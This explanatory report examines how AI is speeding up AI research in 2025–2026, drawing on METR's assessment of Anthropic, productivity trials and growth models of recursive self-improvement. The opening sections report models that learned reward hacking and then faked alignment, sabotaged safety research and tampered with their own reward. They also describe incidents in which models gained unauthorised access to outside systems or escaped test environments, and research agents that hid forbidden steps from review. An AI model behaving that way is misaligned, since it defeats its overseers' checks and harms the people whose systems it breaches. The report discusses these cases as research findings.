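A model that learns to cheat on training tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to exploit scoring, then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments they knew could be exploited. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims and cooperate with malicious users in tests. When it was given the code for the team's own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. If developers gave such a model real research to do, it could directly damage the development of its successors.

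After ordinary safety training on chat-style questions, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. The researchers also tried "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct largely disappeared, perhaps because it no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules. Inoculation prompting makes reward hacking less dangerous, but the developer still ends up with a model that has practised cheating instead of the task.

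In 2026, Anthropic trained a more capable model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can cause severe misconduct, but little evidence of how often it does, because faulty environments were far more concentrated than they would be in normal training.

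Anthropic suspects that remaining faults in its environments contributed to its real security incidents that year, but doesn't consider them the only cause. In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of such severe misbehaviour from its audits before release. It also said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### The halts of 2026

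In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Company | Work affected | Dates and duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August |
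| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks after the July incidents; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September |

Misconduct was only part of the reason for the August pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Besides the RL pause, it had stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, and it restarted them one by one.

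The September pause followed a new incident, in which a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI spotted the problem on 20 September, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of the models 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

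OpenAI's most capable models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored web pages. That restriction could set back their development more than the pause did if it makes them worse at using live websites.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra.

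The new model was better than the last one released. In OpenAI's own results, published in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. The cancelled release therefore delayed the product line but didn't stop it from improving. OpenAI may also have reused much of the work on GPT-6.1.

### How much progress did the halts cost?

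OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Its models had been gaining about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a complete stop of that length would have set them back about 1.1 points. The real loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only some of OpenAI's training. The 90% interval for a single model's score can be about three points wide, so the unbroken trend rules out a stall but not a loss this small.

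Anthropic's record also shows no slowdown. METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8; Infobae, 2026). Anthropic may have progressed even faster without its faulty environments, but any damage they did was too small to cancel the gains.

Monitoring models continues to take computing power after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitors. If the company had to monitor everything this way, it would need 1.2 times as much computing power to do the same work. With computing power tripling each year, it would make up the difference in about two months. The actual delay should be shorter because some work, such as pre-training, doesn't need this monitoring.

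The staff time taken from other projects is harder to estimate. Documented workweeks on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area, and grew faster after the July incident. Existing researchers moved to this work, but OpenAI also hired new people for it, so the increase overstates how much time other projects lost.

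Suppose safety and alignment had taken 10% of all research time in January. With no new hires, a 77% increase in that time would have left about 9% less for everything else. If OpenAI had hired people for all the extra work, other projects would have lost no time. Some safety work also makes models more capable, since a model that stops cheating spends more of its training on the real task.

In spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training or RL to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. Anthropic made this move before the July incidents, partly because it expected outsiders to try to steal its models, so misconduct by its own models was only part of the reason.

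A company that loses 25 days a year to pauses keeps 93% of its training time. Misconduct could cause a stall only if pauses became much longer or more frequent, for instance because each new model defeated the controls built for the last. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still linked its training systems to the outside. That makes further pauses likely, but two pauses of 14 and 11 days are too few to show whether repairs are taking longer.

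### Can AI systems repair the faults?

AI agents might also speed up the repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

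The scoring was designed to avoid the problems that ruin self-produced rewards. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The total score was the geometric mean of the share closed on each of three to five benchmarks, so it fell to zero if any one of them failed to improve. The agents never saw the test questions. The team also used one further benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, to check whether the improvement carried over. Methods that clearly reduced general ability were disqualified.

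The best method improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so varied checks were essential.

The team also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers spent at most eight hours on an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents could choose the best of roughly 150 methods, so their top score is partly luck.

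At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 per problem in model use, not counting the chips they trained on. That is less than the $1,200 it would cost to pay one researcher $150 an hour for eight hours.

The team detected and excluded cheating by agents in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others tried to hide a forbidden step from the automated review. The rate is low, but it doesn't include any cheating the team missed.

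Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a frontier model. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's scores came close to the released model's on the same ten problems. This suggests that developers could make some repairs quickly and with little data, though it doesn't show that the model was safe in other ways.

These agents need a benchmark for the fault they are trying to fix. Anthropic's audits had not detected how severe the misbehaviour behind the summer incidents was, so agents given only those audits would have had no clear target. Anthropic has since added tests for that misbehaviour. Automated repair could shorten later halts, but people or better audits still have to find each new kind of misconduct first.

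## Does AI speed up or slow down the people who build it?

AI very probably speeds up research at the companies that build it, but nobody knows by how much. Estimates of the speedup at Anthropic range from almost nothing to more than a doubling. The best-controlled experiment found that AI slowed programmers down, though they were using tools from early 2025. Newer evidence comes from inside the companies, and outsiders can check very little of it.

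### A trial in which AI made programmers slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR in which 16 experienced programmers worked on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

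The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most studies of AI at work. Programmers normally use AI where they expect it to help, so simply comparing tasks done with and without it would confuse the tool's effect with the task's difficulty.

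The 19% slowdown is out of date, because today's agents can complete far longer tasks than the tools of early 2025. The trial was also small, and its programmers had little to gain from AI, because someone who knows a project that well can often make a change faster than they can explain it to a model. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and high quality standards. The finding that has held up best is that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time.

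In February, METR (2026) published new data suggesting that AI speeds up software developers, but a selection problem made the size of the effect hard to estimate. A trial like this needs people who will do some of their tasks without AI, and those who gain most from AI have the least reason to agree. They may decline to take part, or take part but leave out the tasks they would hate to do without it.

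Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 25%. If the programmer enters only the five that AI doesn't speed up in the trial, the measured saving is zero. This problem gets worse as AI improves, so a randomised trial becomes harder to run as the effect grows.

### More code, but not as much more software

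A programmer who writes code faster doesn't necessarily finish more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper end, that is about twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra code may have made the releases bigger or better, but downloads did not rise to match, so there is little sign that users noticed.

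One likely reason is that people can't review code as fast as AI writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) follows a company with a "2x mandate". Someone still has to read the new code, find its faults and decide whether it belongs in the product. A hypothetical team with 160 working hours a week shows how much this can matter.

| Hours per change | Without AI | With AI | With AI and more faults |
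|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Review | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra repairs later | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Changes per week | 20 | 32 | 23 |

In this example, AI makes writing code three times as fast, but the team's output rises by at most 60%. If each change needs two extra hours of repairs, output rises by only 14%. At three extra hours, the team gains nothing, and beyond that AI slows it down, even though every programmer would correctly report writing code three times as fast.

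AI companies face the same problem, but much of their research code is written for a single experiment and never has to be maintained. They can therefore tolerate more faults in it than in a product, as long as the faults don't change the experiment's result.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, equivalent to more than $150,000 over 250 working days, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked.

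These figures measure use, so an agent that works on the wrong problem raises them as much as one that succeeds. The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot, so researchers could have run more experiments even without agents.

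A fall in requests for help at OpenAI is harder to dismiss as evidence that AI speeds up research. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over a real and tedious part of the work, so the experts who used to answer those questions can do something else.

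Agents still failed at most of the longer tasks that researchers gave them, which is why Naam distrusts the benchmark trends. By October they succeeded at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. In the six months to July, researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of that length. If that was still true in October, agents completed fewer than about 18% of these tasks alone. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine.

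An agent that usually fails can still save time, because a researcher who delegates a task risks only the time it takes to give instructions and check the result:

expected time saved = p × T − c − e × R

Here T is the time the researcher would have needed, p is the agent's chance of success, and c is the time spent on instructions and checking. The last term is the time lost to unnoticed errors, where e is the chance of such an error and R is the time it wastes later.

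If an AI has a 35% chance of completing a six-hour task, and instructing it and checking its work take an hour, the researcher saves 1.1 hours on average. If there is also a 5% chance that a wrong result goes unnoticed and wastes 40 hours of work, the researcher loses 0.9 hours on average. Unnoticed errors waste the most time in research, where a false result can send a team in the wrong direction for weeks. OpenAI's success rates don't measure how often errors go unnoticed.

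People still decide what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's categories, which run from choosing a project to reporting the findings. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Share of output is an imperfect measure of planning, since a good plan may take only a page, but OpenAI also reports that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

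### Two research questions that agents could not answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could take over more of the process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In their "shadow evaluation", they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet published, so the agent can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, and who know the problem well, then grade the result. This avoids both the narrow tasks of most benchmarks and the need to rely on overloaded peer reviewers.

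The team used two papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. The original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

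Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge an approach harshly when it differs from their own. Six days is also much less time than people usually spend on a conference paper. But the result agrees with what OpenAI reports about its own agents, which do a lot of building and very little planning. It also suggests a limit on the present speed-up, because agents that can only carry out other people's ideas will stop making research faster once the researchers run short of ideas worth testing.

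### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of an AI company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts Zvi quotes, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of the code its teams wrote. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

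In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. The team submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't see much of the evidence behind them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's admission that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

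The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

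The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Because it added these newer models, METR estimated a higher acceleration than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with that model.

### How firm is the doubling?

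The 95% interval accounts for noise in the scores, but not for the choices an analyst makes before fitting a trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give an acceleration between 1.1, which would leave little to explain, and 2.9.

When the analysis includes models from other companies, the figure falls to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic had been improving more slowly than the field as a whole. If the field was improving about 35% faster than Anthropic before October 2025, a pace 1.9 times Anthropic's old one would be only 1.4 times the field's old pace. Part of Anthropic's acceleration would then come from catching up with methods its rivals already had. METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

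Its other reasons appear in a German repost of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, and models may improve faster on these than on ordinary work. METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. But METR could also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

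Anthropic had a motive to look fast, since it was preparing to go public when the assessment came out. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's earlier conduct also suggests that it wasn't exaggerating. METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

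METR judged that this understatement mattered for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Did AI cause it?

METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that had no AI, so it relied on ruling out other causes and on employees' reports that AI was a large help. It is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's training compute had not been growing any faster than before.

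The 80% refers only to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, Anthropic's pace would have been 1.18 without AI, so AI multiplied its progress by about 1.6. The table applies the same 80% to METR's other figures.

| Acceleration since October 2025 | Pace without the added help from AI | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest choice of method) | 1.02 | 1.08 |
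| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 (highest choice of method) | 1.38 | 2.1 |

These factors compare the present with the period before October 2025, when researchers were already using AI. AI's total effect today is larger than the table shows if it was helping them then, and smaller if it was slowing them down, as it did the programmers in METR's trial.

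The economists Imas and Garicano instead credit much of the acceleration to faster growth in Anthropic's inputs. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because those inputs also include staff and research compute.

In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress depends on the growth of training compute plus 0.95 times the growth of research compute. If only research compute began to grow twice as fast, the model implies that progress would eventually speed up by about half, even without help from AI. That could explain an acceleration by a factor of 1.4, but not 1.9. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because Anthropic probably redacted the figures they would need.

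The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic spends more on computing power to run its agents, an economist can correctly count the money as a larger input, and METR can correctly count the agents' work as help from AI. The difference matters for forecasting because an acceleration from faster-growing spending will end once spending can't grow any faster, whereas better agents could sustain it for longer.

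The timing of the acceleration gives some support to each side. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic attributed the unusually large jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 to human efforts, but gave no details. AI's share of the credit seems to have grown during the year, as one would expect if the newest models are the first to help a great deal.

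METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is its most important finding on whether progress could stall, but also one of its least certain. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

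Before the assessment, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi. The team changed its mind after seeing the data, which makes its conclusion somewhat more trustworthy than if it had found what it expected, though its members still disagreed about how to read the evidence.

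### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees give much higher estimates than METR does. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that for Claude Mythos 5. The forum user wunan cites an older system card in which the heaviest users reported a median of 2 times, but doubts even that number because people in METR's trial had overestimated the benefit of AI.

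The trial offers a rough way to correct for such optimism. Its programmers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked 0.84 times as fast with it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 reduces a claimed factor of 2 to a modest 1.3, but reduces 12 only to 8, which is still enormous. Either Anthropic's staff overestimate far more than the trial's programmers did, or speeding up individuals speeds up the company much less.

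Both are probably true. METR regards the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. Someone who gets a dozen reports from an agent in a day may count all of them as output, including those they would never have bothered to write. Anthropic's more formal surveys have also had problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in the company's February risk report and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

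Even if the factor of 12 is accurate, the company's pace may only have doubled. Suppose that staff work takes up 55% of the time needed to improve a model, and that the rest is spent waiting for experiments and training runs. If staff then work 12 times as fast, their work takes under 5% of the original time, but the 45% spent waiting remains, so the whole process takes about half as long as before. Even with infinitely fast staff, it would take 45% as long, so in this example speeding staff up further would save little time.

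OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and hold back progress. It adds that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. Agents could loosen that limit by choosing better experiments or reducing the computing power each one needs, but speeding up the staff's work would not be enough.

Anthropic's formal estimates have also risen, though to much lower levels. According to Zvi, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response to METR's assessment from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the research, but that "it's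 hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

### Does the help outweigh the harm?

The pace at which a company's models improve already reflects the damage AI does during their development. In the year when METR measured the acceleration, the models improved faster than before even though Anthropic lost training time to reward hacking, faulty environments and security incidents, and its engineers lost whatever time they spent finding and repairing faults in AI-written code.

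AI's net effect at Anthropic is very probably positive. It could be negative only if other causes explained more than the whole acceleration. That is possible if the true acceleration factor is close to 1.1, but hard to believe at 1.4 or above, given the staff's reports and the fact that training compute did not grow faster. A factor between 1.2 and 1.7 seems most plausible, since it allows for both METR's main estimate and the lower figure that includes other companies.

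If Anthropic lost another 25 days a year, as OpenAI did in its two training pauses, a speedup factor of 1.6 would fall to 1.5. Pauses of that length would cancel the benefit only at the lowest estimate, 1.08.

OpenAI's figures suggest that such restrictions can disrupt research less than their length implies. In August the company moved all work on Astra to more secure systems, and in the following week the computing power used for RL on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers shifted most of it to other models, which used 17% more than before and made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the total computing power used for RL fell by only about 2%. The work on other models was presumably worth less to OpenAI than the work on Astra, or the company would have done it first.

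The evidence for a net benefit is weaker at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because nobody has published an independent assessment and OpenAI's own figures mostly measure activity. Its models' public scores have risen at a nearly steady rate, which neither proves nor rules out a benefit, since each further gain may have become harder to achieve. But OpenAI's researchers keep giving agents longer tasks, succeed with them more often and ask colleagues for help less. METR's trial suggests that they could all be wrong about how much time they save, but they are less likely to be wrong about whether a broken experiment now runs.

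All of this evidence concerns AI as an assistant. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". As long as that's true, people choose the experiments and can catch some of the agents' mistakes before they reach the next model.

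## Can automated research keep ahead of diminishing returns?

Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so AI that speeds up research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the help from better AI grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining ideas, progress could keep accelerating without any more chips or staff. If it grows more slowly, progress will depend on adding more of both. The most detailed public estimate suggests that difficulty is still growing faster, but AI companies don't publish some of the figures behind that calculation, and plausible values for one of them would reverse the result.

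### The growth model behind the dispute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, such as its algorithmic efficiency, and R the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ measures the gain from parallel effort. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of software improvement. Below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

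If AI does all the research, better software also raises R, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI researcher. Suppose R doubles whenever A doubles. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With β = 1 and λ = 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76. With λ = 1.2, it multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes a year.

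| Doubling of A | λ/β = 0.6 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Fifth | 36 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenth | 12 years | 12 months | 3 months |
| All ten together | 47 years | 10 years | 6 years |

At 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite in under eight years. Real development could not follow the formula that far, because companies need time to train and test each model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that growth cannot run to infinity unless the time for each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero. Even if it does not, growth could still be faster than exponential.

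At 0.6, software never stops improving, but each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so capability would rise by fewer points every year and eventually nearly stall. This assumes that nothing else grows. If staff and computing power also grow, even a weak loop amplifies their effect.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the strength of the loop with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If the number is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. The roughly doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a number below 1, at which the loop would fade without growth in other inputs.

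### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In most fields, new ideas are getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Bloom and others (2020), who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that the same is probably true of AI research, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*.

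Increasing difficulty doesn't rule out acceleration, because automated research effort would also grow. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β. When software improves at a steady pace, this ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, as in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a ratio of 1. Whitfill and colleagues used a similar value, 0.95.

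At a ratio of 1, the loop sustains itself only if research effort doubles whenever software does. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition in ECI points:

λ/β × (rise in research productivity per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from measurements of how capability rises with computing power, and it means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With λ/β = 1, each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15%, so productivity has to double roughly every four months at the current pace of progress. The team estimates a rise of only about 9% per point, based on the gains engineers have reported since coding agents appeared. This is about 60% of the strength the loop needs.

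The 9% could be too high, because programmers in METR's trial greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. It could also be too low by now, since the team thinks the figure has been rising. But the growth of algorithmic efficiency matters at least as much. The table keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year and varies only the estimate of efficiency growth.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Implied λ/β | Rise in research productivity needed per ECI point |
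|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (main estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold (central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold (all methods, highest estimate cited) | 2.1 | 7% |

At sixfold growth, the loop would already be at the threshold, and at tenfold it would be above. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these rows is right because companies rarely say how much computing power went into a model. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, a gain of 15 points a year means effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency only doubles, and λ/β is about 0.6. If training compute grows only 1.7-fold, efficiency grows sixfold, and λ/β is 1.6.

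Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort therefore grew faster than threefold a year, the same progress took more work, and λ/β is lower than the table implies.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The main estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is about 1.7 times. Naam points out that even on research tasks that would have taken a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models completed only 86% without help. Anthropic's chart of AI's role in its research shows no tasks that AI completed autonomously.

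These failures matter because the simple model assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two effects of better software. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If a project needs every task done, adding AI researchers helps little while some tasks still require people. The feedback loop could therefore be weak today and become much stronger once AI can do the remaining tasks.

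### When research also needs chips

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, so automated research needs computing power as well as labour. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. More researchers might substitute for chips by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. But if an idea has to be tested on a nearly full-sized model, extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips.

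Economists often write this as:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labour from people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1 when compute and labour are substitutes and below 1 when they are complements. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table gives compute and labour equal weight, and labour rises while compute stays fixed.

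| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the resulting threshold when the supply of chips is fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, growth speeds up when λ/β is above 1, as before. At σ = 1, the ratio has to be above 1/(1 − γ). If labour and compute are complements, growth speeds up only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

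One study tried to measure σ, which describes how easily computing power and researchers can substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. The data fit this pattern, with σ estimated at about 2.6.

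Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments instead of computing power. Experiments on nearly full-sized models take more computation as frontier models grow, so their price rose faster than wages even though each operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

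The data are too weak to decide between these answers. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption keeps that number constant. If it actually rose over time, the estimate of −0.1 could be badly wrong.

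### How much credit do the chips deserve?

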